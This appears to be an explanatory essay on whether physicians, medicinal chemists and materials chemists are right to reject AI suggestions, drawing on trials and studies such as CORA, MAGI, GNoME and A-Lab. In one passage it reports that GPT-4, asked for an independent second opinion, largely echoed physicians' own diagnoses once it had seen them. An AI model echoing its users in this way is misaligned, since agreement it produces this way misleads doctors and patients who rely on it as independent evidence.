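The dermatology trial reported enough detail to fill this in. Physicians answered 736 questions in total, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer. In 31 cases they kept a correct answer when CORA was wrong. In 67 cases they ended up wrong although CORA was right: in 61 of them they had started with a wrong answer and never adopted CORA's, and in 6 they abandoned a correct answer that CORA had also given. As percentages of all the questions, that makes

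87.5 + 4.2 − 9.1 = 82.6

so departing from the AI cost the physicians about five percentage points. In 219 cases either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both, and CORA was the one that was right in 171 of them (78%).

The physicians weren't rejecting advice at random. When CORA was wrong they kept their correct answer 65% of the time, and when it was right and they were wrong they switched to its answer 64% of the time. But they relied heavily on whether its sources seemed to support what it had answered:

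| Physician's view of the sources | Adopted CORA's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues emphasise the danger in the top row, where a source on the right topic persuaded physicians to give up correct answers. In the bottom row, where no source seemed to support CORA, physicians resisted bad advice very well but also rejected good advice. CORA was still right in 50 of these 75 disagreements, and the physicians' scepticism saved 23 correct answers but lost them 33.

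Some of the counts are small, and the physicians may have judged sources more harshly when they disliked the answer, although they were told to rate answers and sources separately. They also saw each question twice, which could have improved their answers even without AI.

Doctors in the kidney trial showed a much stronger tendency to reject good advice. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but doctors corrected only 85 of them. After an incorrect suggestion, they changed only 1 of 69 correct first answers to a wrong one. Private information can't explain the rejections, because the doctors saw the same written cases as GPT-5. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that the doctors had trouble recognising when GPT-5 was right.

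Doctors in the AI group got 25% of cases right before seeing the suggestion, compared with 37% in the group without AI. Perhaps the AI group's doctors put less effort into their first answers because they knew help was coming. Comparing the two groups is therefore a better way to judge how much GPT-5 helped than looking at the AI group's rise from 25% to 58%.

In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered before seeing GPT-4's opinion then changed their final diagnosis or next steps for the better in 52 cases and for the worse in 12. GPT-4 was supposed to give an independent opinion, but when it had read the physician's answers, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it hadn't. Doctors who ask a model for a second opinion should probably not show it their own diagnosis first, since agreement is weak evidence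 if their answer influenced the model's.

### Does the pair ever beat the better partner?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than the people alone when they were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Losses were typical in decision-making tasks. There were signs of gains in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, but few experiments had tested those.

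The arithmetic above suggests why it matters whether the doctor or the AI is more accurate. A doctor who is more accurate overall can often tell when the AI has made a mistake, so they tend to be right when they disagree with it. A less accurate doctor usually can't tell, so their confident corrections are more likely to be wrong.

Those experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so nearly all of them predate current language models. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, reports that systematic reviews and meta-analyses from 2026 found widely varying results for clinicians working with language models. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial in which 92 physicians made decisions about treatment and testing, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but not clearly higher than GPT-4 alone. This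 fits the pattern in the older experiments.

However, *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* summarises a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which physicians' input improved language models' diagnoses of complex cases. The physicians contributed to the model's answer instead of deciding whether to accept it, which may be a better use of their knowledge.

### What a written case leaves out

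Whoever prepares a written case has already done part of the doctor's job by questioning the patient, deciding which findings were worth recording and removing most of the irrelevant ones. A doctor reading the case can't notice that the patient is breathless when walking in, or ask another question. This favours the AI, because it removes information that only the doctor would have had.

The gap between models and clinicians does seem to narrow with real patients. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Chen and colleagues of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, which found that models beat clinicians in only 33% of comparisons. They won less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those comparisons must have involved older models, so the share would probably be higher now, but models may well still do worse on more realistic tasks.

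A study by Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science* in April 2026, tested a language model on records from 76 real emergency department cases. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases with only the information available when the patient first arrived, compared with 50–55% for experienced physicians. The model's lead was greatest at this stage, when the least information was available. But the study tested reasoning from text, and a doctor in the emergency room also sees and hears the patient, which probably helps most when the record is almost empty.

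Doctors may also turn down a medically sound suggestion because they have to consider cost and time. A language model can easily list every textbook test and referral, but a family doctor has a short appointment and may spread tests over several visits. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians reviewed AI recommendations and adopted some of them. The AI's advice brought their plans closer to published guidelines and seldom made them worse. One physician rightly rejected a suggestion to start thyroid hormone before a second test had confirmed the diagnosis, a decision that required knowing when to wait but no private information.

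Records of everyday use are much larger than these trials but harder to interpret. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 online primary care visits in which clinicians saw an AI's list of possible diagnoses. They chose its top suggestion in 61% of visits and something on the list in 84%. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, because the clinicians saw the list before they decided. In the other 16%, clinicians chose a diagnosis the AI hadn't listed, and only follow-up of those patients could show how often the clinicians were right.

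## What are medicinal chemists drawing on when they turn down a molecule?

A drug discovery team can think up far more molecules than it can make. In the mid-2000s, a Sanofi team targeting Factor Xa, a protein that helps blood to clot, made and tested about 14 compounds a month and had to postpone or drop all its other ideas. Molecules have since become much easier to propose, and generative AI can produce 100,000 structures for a single project. Medicinal chemists, who design and make candidate drugs, therefore turn down nearly every molecule proposed.

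This stage is called lead optimisation. The team already has a promising compound and keeps modifying it until some version is good enough to develop further. Mas, Filoche-Rommé and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the future of lead optimization*, score the Factor Xa compounds with a weighted geometric mean:

score = (potency³ × solubility × oil–water balance)^(1/5)

Each property gets a rating between 0.05 and 1. Potency, meaning how little of the compound it takes to block the protein, counts three times as much as each other property. Suppose one molecule rates 0.9 for potency and oil–water balance but only 0.1 for solubility. Its score is 0.58, so it ranks below a molecule that rates 0.7 for everything. An ordinary weighted average would have ranked it higher, by 0.74 to 0.70. Chemists can reject a molecule at a glance partly because one bad property can ruin it.

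The formula has no term for toxicity or ease of synthesis. Chemists also have to judge both, usually before anyone has made the molecule and years before anyone could learn whether it would have become a medicine.

### What a chemist may know

A chemist may turn down a molecule because they worked on a similar one in a failed, unpublished project. Lowe (2015), in a column for the trade magazine Contract Pharma, calls this a common reason. But he points out that it isn't always easy to tell whether the project failed because of the compound or because of its target, the protein it was meant to act on.

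Chemists also learn the quirks of particular laboratory tests. Some compounds look active only because they interfere with the test, and others act on many proteins at once. *The essential roles of chemistry in high-throughput screening triage* argues that academic screening has too few people trained to spot these compounds, and that many published "discoveries" are probably compounds of these kinds. A model trained on those publications would learn their mistakes.

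Chemists also consider what the laboratory can make. Mas and colleagues note that one molecule may be a necessary step in making two others. A chemist may therefore sensibly prefer a mediocre compound that leads to others over a better-looking one that needs a whole new synthesis. For older projects, the records of these dependencies are often in paper notebooks, which are unlikely to be in any model's data.

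A chemist can also reject a molecule without any of this knowledge. Lowe admits that chemists start by rejecting things they have good reason to fear and slide into rejecting things they don't recognise.

### Nineteen chemists and 3,700 fragments

Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012), in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, asked 19 chemists at Novartis to sort about 3,700 fragments, small molecules that chemists build up into drugs. The chemists received the fragments in eight batches over two months. They saw each fragment's structure and two basic figures, but no test results. They picked the fragments they would be willing to work on if a screen had found them active.

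The researchers then trained models to predict each chemist's choices from 14 kinds of information, such as size, polarity and the arrangement of rings. Most models needed only one or two of the 14. When the researchers tested the method on simulated chemists with known rules, it could correctly identify at least four kinds of information. A rule based on one kind can still be subtle. One chemist chose mostly by which chemical groups a fragment had, but the same group could count for or against it depending on what else the fragment contained.

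Chemists who considered the same feature often had different preferences about it. Rings were the best single predictor of choices for eight of the 19 chemists, but one chemist favoured simple unfused rings that another avoided. The share of fragments a chemist accepted ranged from 7% to 97%. Agreement between two different chemists averaged 0.28 on a scale where 1 means identical choices. When 227 of the fragments reappeared in a later batch, chemists' agreement with their own earlier choices averaged 0.52.

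At least three-quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments (7% rejected, 1% accepted). Kutchukian and colleagues conclude that chemists agree mainly on what is undesirable, and they suggest that people remember bad experiences better than good ones.

However, the imbalance may arise mostly because chemists accepted only 45% of fragments on average, which makes a large majority against a fragment more likely than one for it. If 19 chemists each accepted 45% of fragments at random, at least 15 of them would reject the same fragment about 2.8% of the time and accept the same one about 0.3% of the time. The real chemists reached a large majority nearly three times as often as random choice would produce, so they did share some judgements, but the imbalance is weak evidence that they share dislikes more than likes.

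In a questionnaire afterwards, the chemists named about eight criteria each on average, around four times as many as the models needed. The criteria they named had no systematic relation to the ones the models found. One chemist selected mainly by size, which is about the easiest property to see, but didn't mention it.

The chemists may still use the other criteria they reported. Novartis had already removed fragments that dissolved poorly or contained groups that chemists avoid, such as epoxides. A chemist who always rejects epoxides would have had none to reject, so no model could have detected the rule.

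### How much disagreement can knowledge survive?

The same chemist judging the same structure differently a few weeks later is noise, or nearly all of it is. Disagreement between chemists is harder to interpret. Suppose half of all molecules are good and each chemist classifies 70% of them correctly, with independent mistakes. Two such chemists agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

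Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so chemists who agree about that often can seem to know almost nothing, even if they know a good deal. High agreement wouldn't prove much either, because chemists can share a prejudice, such as the one Lowe describes against molecules like metformin.

Chemists can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Much of the spread in acceptance rates, from 7% to 97%, came from how strict the chemists were. Those who said they were choosing only the best fragments accepted 13% on average, while those who said they were removing only the worst accepted 61%. Two chemists could rank every fragment identically and still disagree about half of them if one were much stricter.

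Kutchukian and colleagues add that a project can have several good solutions, and that chemists may favor the ones that suit their own skills. One chemist may turn down a molecule because they don't know how to make its relatives, while a colleague who does know accepts it, and both are right. *What is your true decision metric*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that when a list contains many similar compounds, chemists pick among them arbitrarily because nobody wants them all. This probably explains less of the disagreement at Novartis, which had chosen the fragments partly for their diversity and didn't limit how many a chemist could accept.

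An earlier study asked chemists to reject compounds instead of selecting them, which is closer to a veto. *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds* (Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram, 2004) used a real review at the drug company Pharmacia, which was deciding what to buy for its collection. Thirteen chemists went through about 22,000 compounds in 11 lists. The researchers had secretly added the same 250 compounds to every list, and a very experienced senior chemist had already rejected all 250. Most of the chemists reviewed two lists, so they saw the 250 twice.

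The chemists were not very consistent in what they rejected. According to a summary in *Estimation of synthetic accessibility score of drug-like molecules* (Ertl and Schuffenhauer, 2009), only 24% of the compounds that one chemist rejected were also rejected by another. How much agreement this shows depends on how many of the 250 compounds the second chemist rejected overall. If they rejected 24%, the overlap is no better than chance, but if they rejected only 5%, it would show a lot of shared judgement.

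Chemists may agree more about narrower questions. Kutchukian and colleagues cite studies in which one chemist's ratings of how easy compounds are to make explained 50–84% of the variation in another's, compared with 40–56% for how drug-like the compounds looked. That would fit the idea that intuition is most trustworthy where feedback is quick. (Ertl and Schuffenhauer give 0.40–0.56 as the correlation between ratings of ease of synthesis, so one of the two summaries may have mislabelled a result.)

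Even a rule based on one or two features could work well. Kutchukian and colleagues cite a comparison across 20 forecasting problems, in which simple rules that ignored most of the information predicted new cases better than regressions that used all of it. Their own study didn't record how any fragment turned out, so we don't know whether the chemists' rules worked that well. A later project, *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, trained a model on Novartis chemists' preferences, but imitating those preferences doesn't show that they were right.

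Disagreement does become harmful when several people each have a veto. The skilled expert in the first section's example rejects 80% of bad suggestions and 40% of good ones. If three such chemists review a list independently and any of them can strike out a molecule, almost no bad molecules survive (0.8%), but only 22% of the good ones do. Lowe says the structures that survive such a process are the safest and most boring. Lajiness and colleagues also warn that rejecting a compound effectively rules out similar structures.

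### Can chemists spot a molecule designed by AI?

*From Benchmark to Bench* (Llompart, Guner and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent called MAGI on nine past lead-optimisation campaigns from GSK, Sanofi and AstraZeneca. MAGI uses the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, which either designs molecules itself or runs REINVENT 4, a program that generates structures and learns to produce ones with better scores. The researchers gave MAGI a starting compound and a few related compounds that had been measured, but withheld the compounds that the companies went on to make. MAGI then shortlisted about five molecules in each of five rounds.

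Four chemists answered 28 questions without knowing where the molecules came from. In 12 questions, they saw one of the agent's molecules beside a similar real one and had to say which was AI-generated. In another 11, they chose which of several molecules to test next, and in the remaining five, they judged the agent's reasoning about how structure affects a compound's properties. They could not tell the agent's molecules from the real ones, and they did not prefer either. They found the reasoning plausible but incomplete.

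This panel had only four chemists judging 12 pairs, which gives at most 48 answers. If the chemists could pick out the AI's molecule 60% of the time, a test that size would have only about a one-in-five chance of showing it. The language model may also have seen some of the real compounds in its training data, since GSK had published its four series.

The test also left out most of what a chemist might know. The four chemists had only what was on the page, without a live project's history of earlier compounds and the trouble they caused. The result doesn't show whether AI-designed molecules would work, but it suggests that they no longer look wrong, which makes a rejection based on looks alone harder to defend.

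### Success by prediction

Nobody made MAGI's molecules, so "success" in the nine campaigns means that a predictive model predicted a good enough value for at least one molecule. The table shows each campaign's results. R² is the share of variation in measured values that the predictor explains on compounds kept out of its training. The rank correlations show how well the predictor ranked the later Sanofi compounds.

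| Campaign | Property to improve | Predictor | Target reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSK, series 1 | Solubility | R² 0.48, target outside training range | No |
| GSK, series 2 | Passage through membranes | R² 0.41 | With REINVENT only |
| GSK, series 3 and 4 | Oil–water balance | R² 0.74 | Yes |
| AstraZeneca | Oil–water balance | R² 0.74 | Yes |
| Sanofi, Factor Xa and PPARδ | Potency | Rank correlation above 0.4 | Yes |
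| Sanofi, MMP-8 | Potency | Rank correlation above 0.4 | No |
| Sanofi, renin | Potency | Rank correlation about 0.31 | No |

Llompart and colleagues conclude that success depended on the predictors and not on how the agent generated molecules. The table mostly supports this, though with nine campaigns the pattern is loose, and MMP-8 doesn't fit it well.

The first GSK series shows most clearly what went wrong. The starting compound dissolved at 330 micromolar and the goal was about 1,300, but the most soluble compound in the predictor's training data reached only about 200. After the agent detected the problem, it switched to a related measure of solubility whose training data covered a much wider range, and its proposals then improved by that measure.

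The agent's molecules may have been good despite a failure of this kind. A predictor whose outputs all fall within a narrow range will never give a very high solubility value, even for a very soluble molecule. An overoptimistic predictor would make the opposite mistake, producing successes that chemists could not reproduce in the laboratory. Chemists would have to make and test the molecules to find out whether they were good.

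### Replaying old projects

Replays can use real measurements if they include only compounds that somebody made. Mas and colleagues did this with four old Sanofi projects, including the renin and Factor Xa projects above. The Factor Xa replay starts in October 2002, when the company had tested 154 compounds. Each month, a selection strategy chooses from the compounds the real team made that month and any left over from earlier months, without access to their test results. It picks half as many compounds as the team made that month, and their results are then revealed. After five years, the replay has revealed results for 58% of the project's 1,015 compounds.

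Random picks found about half of the best 1% of compounds, as one would expect. A strategy that always took the compounds with the best predicted scores found 90% of them. Another, which also favoured compounds unlike those it had already tested, found all 11. So with a model's help, the project could probably have found its best compounds with about half the work. (The MMP-8 project gave a different pattern, perhaps because its compounds came at sparser intervals.)

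One strategy copied chemists' popular habit of choosing the compounds most similar to those already known to be good. It found every top compound in two chemical families but missed other families entirely, so overall it did about as well as chance. The missed families are in the data only because Sanofi's chemists made them, which suggests that the chemists explored more widely than the strategy based on their habit.

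These replays cannot test whether chemists were right to reject a molecule, because they include only compounds the chemists chose to make. There are no measurements for the molecules the chemists designed and dropped, which might have been better or far worse. The model could rank the ideas the chemists accepted, which is useful. The replays also let a strategy skip a compound that the chemists needed as a step towards a later one, which makes the strategy look more efficient than it could have been.

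### Almost nobody makes the rejects

No published study seems to have checked whether chemists were right to turn down molecules by making and testing those molecules. The closest is an experiment by Lyu and colleagues, described on the drug discovery blog Practical Fragments (2019). They used docking, which calculates how well a molecule fits into a protein, to rank 138 million molecules against a dopamine receptor. They then tested 124 top-ranked molecules chosen by hand and another 114 chosen by score alone.

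About 24% of each set bound to the receptor, but the hand-picked hits typically bound more tightly, so human judgement seems to have improved the quality of the hits but not their number. With sets this small, though, the true hit rates could differ by up to about 11 percentage points in either direction. The other 114 molecules also weren't rejects. They presumably included many that the researchers would have accepted, which would hide some of the difference between what people accept and what they reject.

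*AI is a viable alternative to high throughput screening* reports on 318 projects in which a neural network called AtomNet searched for active compounds, and says that AtomNet succeeded without people choosing by hand among its results. So a program can find active molecules without a chemist's veto, but these results don't show what the veto would have added.

Both studies also concern the first step, finding a molecule that binds. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a 2026 perspective, stresses that this step involves only some of the properties that matter in a drug. A chemist who rejects a molecule because the liver would destroy it may be right even if the molecule binds very well.

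A team making 14 compounds a month could test its chemists' rejections directly, without great expense, by reserving two places for randomly chosen molecules they had rejected. That would give 24 results in a year. If the chemists were as good as the skilled expert in the first section, about 18% of the rejected molecules would be good, compared with 56% of the accepted ones. The test would very probably detect a gap that wide, but a small gap would take much longer to detect. Some rejected molecules are impossible to make, which would also count in the chemists' favour.

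### When the predictor has no examples

The best argument for listening to chemists' doubts is that AI designs often lie outside the chemistry that the predictors were trained on. The training compounds are a biased sample because people chose which ones to make. They cluster around a few projects, and many are near-copies of each other. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* describes a dataset of bitter compounds in which parts of sugar rings were the best markers of bitterness. Natural products are often bitter and often contain sugars, so the association was real, but it mostly didn't explain the taste. A chemist would notice that mistake immediately, but similar ones are usually much harder to see.

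Searching a huge number of candidates makes matters worse, because it tends to pick out molecules the predictor has overestimated. REINVENT generated about 96,000 structures for the GSK solubility campaign. If all of them were equally soluble and the predictor's errors were random and independent, the top-ranked molecule would look better than it really is by more than four times the predictor's typical error. Real errors are not independent, since similar molecules share them, but a chemist should still expect the most overestimates at the top of a long list.

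Molecules that are unfamiliar to the predictor are often unfamiliar to chemists too, and Lowe distrusts "never seen one of those" as a reason to reject a molecule. A chemist's doubt deserves more weight when it rests on knowledge that applies to new structures, such as the fact that a certain chemical group breaks down in acid.

Mas and colleagues' replay also shows that caution can lead to missing good compounds. They tried the strategy of picking the compounds with the best predicted scores, but limited it to compounds that closely resembled one already tested. This is a standard safeguard against relying on a predictor for compounds unlike those it was trained on. With this limit, the strategy found roughly 55% of the top 5% of Factor Xa compounds, about the same as random picking, compared with about 85% without it.

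The two tasks were different, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict MAGI's. The replay needed only a rough ranking of compounds that chemists had already thought worth making, and the model learned from new measurements every month. MAGI's predictors had to give accurate values for molecules that nobody had vetted or measured, and they received no corrections.

A chemist who says "I don't believe that predicted solubility" about an unfamiliar molecule may well be right, but that doubt is a reason to measure the solubility rather than to think it is low. The team should probably make the molecule if it takes two days, but if it takes three months, the same doubt may be enough to turn it down.

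## Are materials chemists right about which experiments and compounds to avoid?

Medicinal chemists almost never make the molecules they turn down, so nobody knows how many good ones they lose. Chemists who work on inorganic materials, such as ceramics and alloys, have come closer to finding out. One group deliberately ran reactions that chemists tend to avoid, and these worked about as often as the usual ones. Other chemists objected in print to crystals that AI systems had proposed or reportedly made, and those objections have held up better than the habit of avoiding certain reactions.

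### Running the reactions nobody runs

In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019), Jia, Lynch and colleagues studied a family of crystals called amine-templated metal oxides. To make one, a chemist mixes a metal compound with water and an amine (an organic molecule containing nitrogen), adjusts the acidity, and heats the mixture in a sealed pressure vessel. Different amines give very different crystals, so chemists looking for new crystals should try many amines.

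Chemists tend to reuse familiar compounds and reaction conditions. A public database contains 5,010 crystals from one family, made with 415 amines, and 70 of those amines (17%) account for 79% of the crystals. Notebooks from the researchers' own laboratory show a similar habit with acidity. Over three years, three students ran 557 reactions of one type, nearly all at pH 8, the value in an earlier published recipe.

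The popular amines might have been popular because they were cheaper or better at forming crystals. Jia and colleagues tested this with 55 amines that cost about the same, 27 popular and 28 rare in the database or missing from it. They generated 10 recipes at random for each, varying the acidity and the amount of amine, and ran 548 reactions. The students who ran and scored the reactions didn't know which amines were popular. A reaction succeeded only if it gave a crystal big enough for standard X-ray analysis, which a chemist needs to publish a new structure.

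At least one recipe worked for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%). That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). With so few amines tested, the true success rate of the popular ones could be anywhere from about 36 percentage points lower to 12 points higher, so a modest advantage is still possible. But a modest advantage wouldn't explain why chemists use a few amines so heavily.

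The students' preference for pH 8 looks better justified. The random recipes ranged from pH 1 to pH 8, and those with a higher pH were more likely to work. But reactions also succeeded over a wide range of lower values, so the students were wrong to use pH 8 almost exclusively.

Many chemists probably never considered the unpopular amines, so it would be unfair to call all of them rejected. *Confessions of an Irrational Chemist* compares the habit of reusing popular amines to eating at a well-known chain restaurant, where the food is always passable but never exciting. A chemist who needs one good crystal loses nothing by using a familiar amine, if it works as often as any other, but the field then learns little about the other 345.

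The experiment covered a single type of reaction, and the random recipes clustered around published ones, so it provides little evidence about very unusual conditions. Popularity is also sometimes deserved. Jia and colleagues mention polyethylene glycol, an additive for crystallising proteins, which appears in 36% of database entries but works 59% of the time. Protein crystallographers would apparently do better to use it more often.

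### Training a model on human choices

AI systems that plan chemical syntheses usually learn from records of what chemists have done, so they may pick up chemists' habits. Jia and colleagues trained one set of models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 random reactions with the same 37 amines. They tested the models on 110 new random reactions with 11 amines that were not in the training data.

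The best model trained on human choices was right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the best model trained on random reactions. Always predicting failure would have been right 63% of the time, since 69 of the 110 reactions failed, so training on human choices added very little accuracy for these new amines.

The two models disagreed about 23 of the reactions. Each time, the model trained on human choices predicted failure and the other predicted success. The reaction worked in 16 of the 23 cases. A laboratory that used the human-trained model to decide which reactions to skip would have skipped more than half of all the reactions that worked. It would also have found no crystal for two of the seven amines that could produce one.

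One result favours the human records. The researchers searched a much larger set of random recipes for ones that only one of the models predicted would succeed. For two amines, both models had such recipes, and the researchers tested 10 per model for each amine. The human-trained model's recipes worked in 16 of 20 trials and the other model's in 12 of 20. The difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.3), but it is plausible because chemists' records contain plenty of information about the conditions they use often, so a model trained on them may be reliable when it predicts success under those conditions. For six other amines, the human-trained model had no such recipes, while the other model's recipes produced at least one good crystal for each amine.

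In this experiment, chemists' habits were some guide to which conditions to try but a much weaker guide to which to avoid, because chemists had tried the favoured conditions hundreds of times and the others hardly at all.

### Crystals that exist on paper

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, and it listed about 385,000 of them as stable. Stability here is calculated using density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method that estimates a crystal's energy. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of competing compounds made from the same elements would have a lower energy. Materials scientists call the boundary formed by these lowest energies the convex hull.

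Cheetham and Seshadri, two experimental chemists with decades of experience, examined samples of the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They argue that a worthwhile prediction should be credible, meaning that somebody could make the compound, and novel, meaning that it is more than a trivial variation on a known compound. It should also show some sign of being useful. They found little evidence of compounds that met all three standards.

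Their complaint about usefulness is the easiest to check. More than 41,000 of the entries, about 11%, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, which makes it too scarce to use in batteries.

To assess novelty, Cheetham and Seshadri drew 10 entries from the list at random and found a known crystal structure that matched each one, usually after allowing for differences in symmetry. With a sample this small, up to about a quarter of the list, or nearly 100,000 crystals, could still be new. They expect the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds, though they hadn't found any.

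The objection about credibility is that some crystals GNoME lists as ordered may in fact be disordered. A crystal is a repeating pattern of positions, or sites. In an ordered crystal each element has its own sites, while in a disordered one two or more elements share a set of sites at random. GNoME's list includes a compound of terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen in which the terbium and samarium atoms sit on separate sites. The two metals have the same charge and nearly the same size, so a chemist would expect them to mix. If they do, the supposedly new crystal is a variant of a familiar one.

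The calculation misses this because it treats the crystal as if it were at absolute zero, where only energy matters. At the temperatures chemists use to make most inorganic compounds, entropy favours mixing. If two elements in equal amounts share a set of sites completely at random, the advantage per site at 1,000 °C is

k × T × ln 2 = 0.0862 × 1,273 × 0.693 ≈ 76 meV

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvin and meV (millielectronvolts) is a unit suited to single atoms. The ordered crystal survives only if keeping the elements apart saves more energy than that. Elements that differ a lot can easily save enough, and many ordered crystals exist. Terbium and samarium are so alike that they almost certainly can't.

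Placing similar metals on separate sites also makes a crystal less symmetrical. Cheetham and Seshadri therefore checked whether GNoME's whole list contains too many crystals of low symmetry, as it should if the problem were common. The four most common symmetry types on the list, which cover about a third of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types among known crystals lacks it, and that type covers 1% of known structures. The objection began with a few odd-looking entries, but it also fits this pattern across the list of nearly 385,000.

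Cheetham and Seshadri found the overall compositions believable and thought that much of the problem could be fixed by giving the system some chemical knowledge, such as the fact that the rare-earth metals behave almost identically.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab, the automated laboratory at Berkeley, was supposed to turn such predictions into real powders. Its robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and software analyzed the X-ray diffraction pattern of each product to check whether the target had formed. (A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, producing a series of peaks characteristic of its structure.) The A-Lab attempted 58 targets in 17 days and reported making 41 of them.

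Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the published patterns. They examined 36 syntheses that the A-Lab's researchers had classed as full successes, and found at least one of four problems in 35 of them:

| Problem | Syntheses affected |
|---|---|
| The X-ray pattern fits the claimed structure very badly | 18 |
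| The researchers fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the metals are ordered, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the standard database of known crystals | 3 |

For example, chemists can check a predicted compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen by looking for an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, which should appear if the magnesium and nickel sit on separate sites. The A-Lab's pattern has no such peak. It looks like the pattern of an ordinary mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides, which chemists have studied for many years.

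The evidence is less decisive for five compounds of lead and antimony. Chemists described disordered versions of them in the 1980s, but some of the metals, such as tin and antimony, scatter X-rays so similarly that the A-Lab's patterns could hardly have shown whether the metals were ordered. Leeman and colleagues argue that the known compound is the simpler explanation, and that anyone claiming a new one has to prove it. That is a good reason not to call these compounds discoveries, but it doesn't prove that the A-Lab failed to make the ordered crystals it predicted.

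In *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues at the A-Lab re-examined the patterns by hand and upheld 36 of 40 reported successes, finding the other four inconclusive. They dropped one further compound because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. The journal's reviewers checked the new analysis. The researchers also conceded the point about novelty, explaining that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

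The researchers count 36 successes, while their critics count no new materials. These figures conflict less than they seem to. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the corrected count includes partly disordered versions of the targets. Leeman and colleagues would call most of those known compounds. The critics clearly won the argument about novelty, but the researchers didn't accept in their correction that the software had misread most of the patterns.

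Leeman and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that software couldn't yet be trusted to analyse these patterns alone. According to Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, the A-Lab's researchers have since published a method that flags ambiguous patterns for a human expert.

### Making the predicted crystals

In November 2026, Di Gianluca and colleagues provided some evidence on whether the disorder objection predicts failure. They tried to make 34 three-element compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a further week, and took X-ray patterns of the results.

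Only eight of the 34 formed an ordered compound, either in a predicted structure or in a slightly less stable arrangement of the same elements. Three of the eight turned out to be known already. By the strictest standard, the project discovered three new compounds. It also provided the first structure for a fourth compound, which chemists had mentioned in 1974.

The researchers calculated a probability of disorder for each formula, using a model from *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* by Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025). The model uses only the elements in a compound and their proportions, so it is a rough numerical version of the chemists' objection. The table sorts the 34 results by that probability.

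| Result | Disorder probability above 50% | Disorder probability below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered compound | 0 | 8 |
| Disordered version of the predicted crystal | 9 | 1 |
| Anything else, mostly a mixture of other compounds | 5 | 11 |
| Total | 14 | 20 |

None of the 14 compounds with a high probability of disorder formed as predicted, and nine of them appeared disordered, as a critic would have expected. Two things weaken this evidence a little. For three of the nine, an ordered crystal would have given almost the same X-ray pattern, so the prediction may have been right. The researchers had also picked eight of the 34 targets partly because the model gave them a low probability of disorder, and those eight may have been more likely to form for other reasons. Without them, 3 of 12 low-disorder compounds formed as predicted, compared with 0 of 14 high-disorder ones, and chance would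 produce a gap that large about one time in 12.

The objection about disorder also doesn't apply to most of the failures. Of the 26 compounds that didn't form, 10 gave a disordered version and 11 separated into mixtures of other compounds. For those 11, the database may have lacked a competing compound, the calculated energies may have been wrong, or the temperature may have changed which compounds were stable. Errors in the energies are common, since 14 of the 31 targets listed in more than one database were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

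Di Gianluca and colleagues therefore combined three conditions: a disorder probability below 20%, an energy below the hull in one particular database, and a calculation showing that the crystal's vibrations wouldn't change its structure. Eight of the 11 targets that met all three conditions formed, and none of the other 23 did. The researchers appear to have chosen this combination after seeing the results, so it will probably do less well on new compounds. Even so, a chemist using these three checks could reject two-thirds of such a list and lose few compounds that would have formed.

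Disorder may be widespread among predicted materials. According to the Fritz Haber Institute's *New International Study Uncovers Major Limitations in AI-Driven Materials Discovery*, the model from Jakob and colleagues found signs of disorder in over 80% of the predicted materials in one dataset. That figure is itself a prediction, and nobody has made most of these materials. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, raises the same objection to MatterGen, Microsoft's crystal-generating model. The compound Microsoft chose to demonstrate MatterGen was disordered when synthesized, and chemists had already made that disordered form in 1971.

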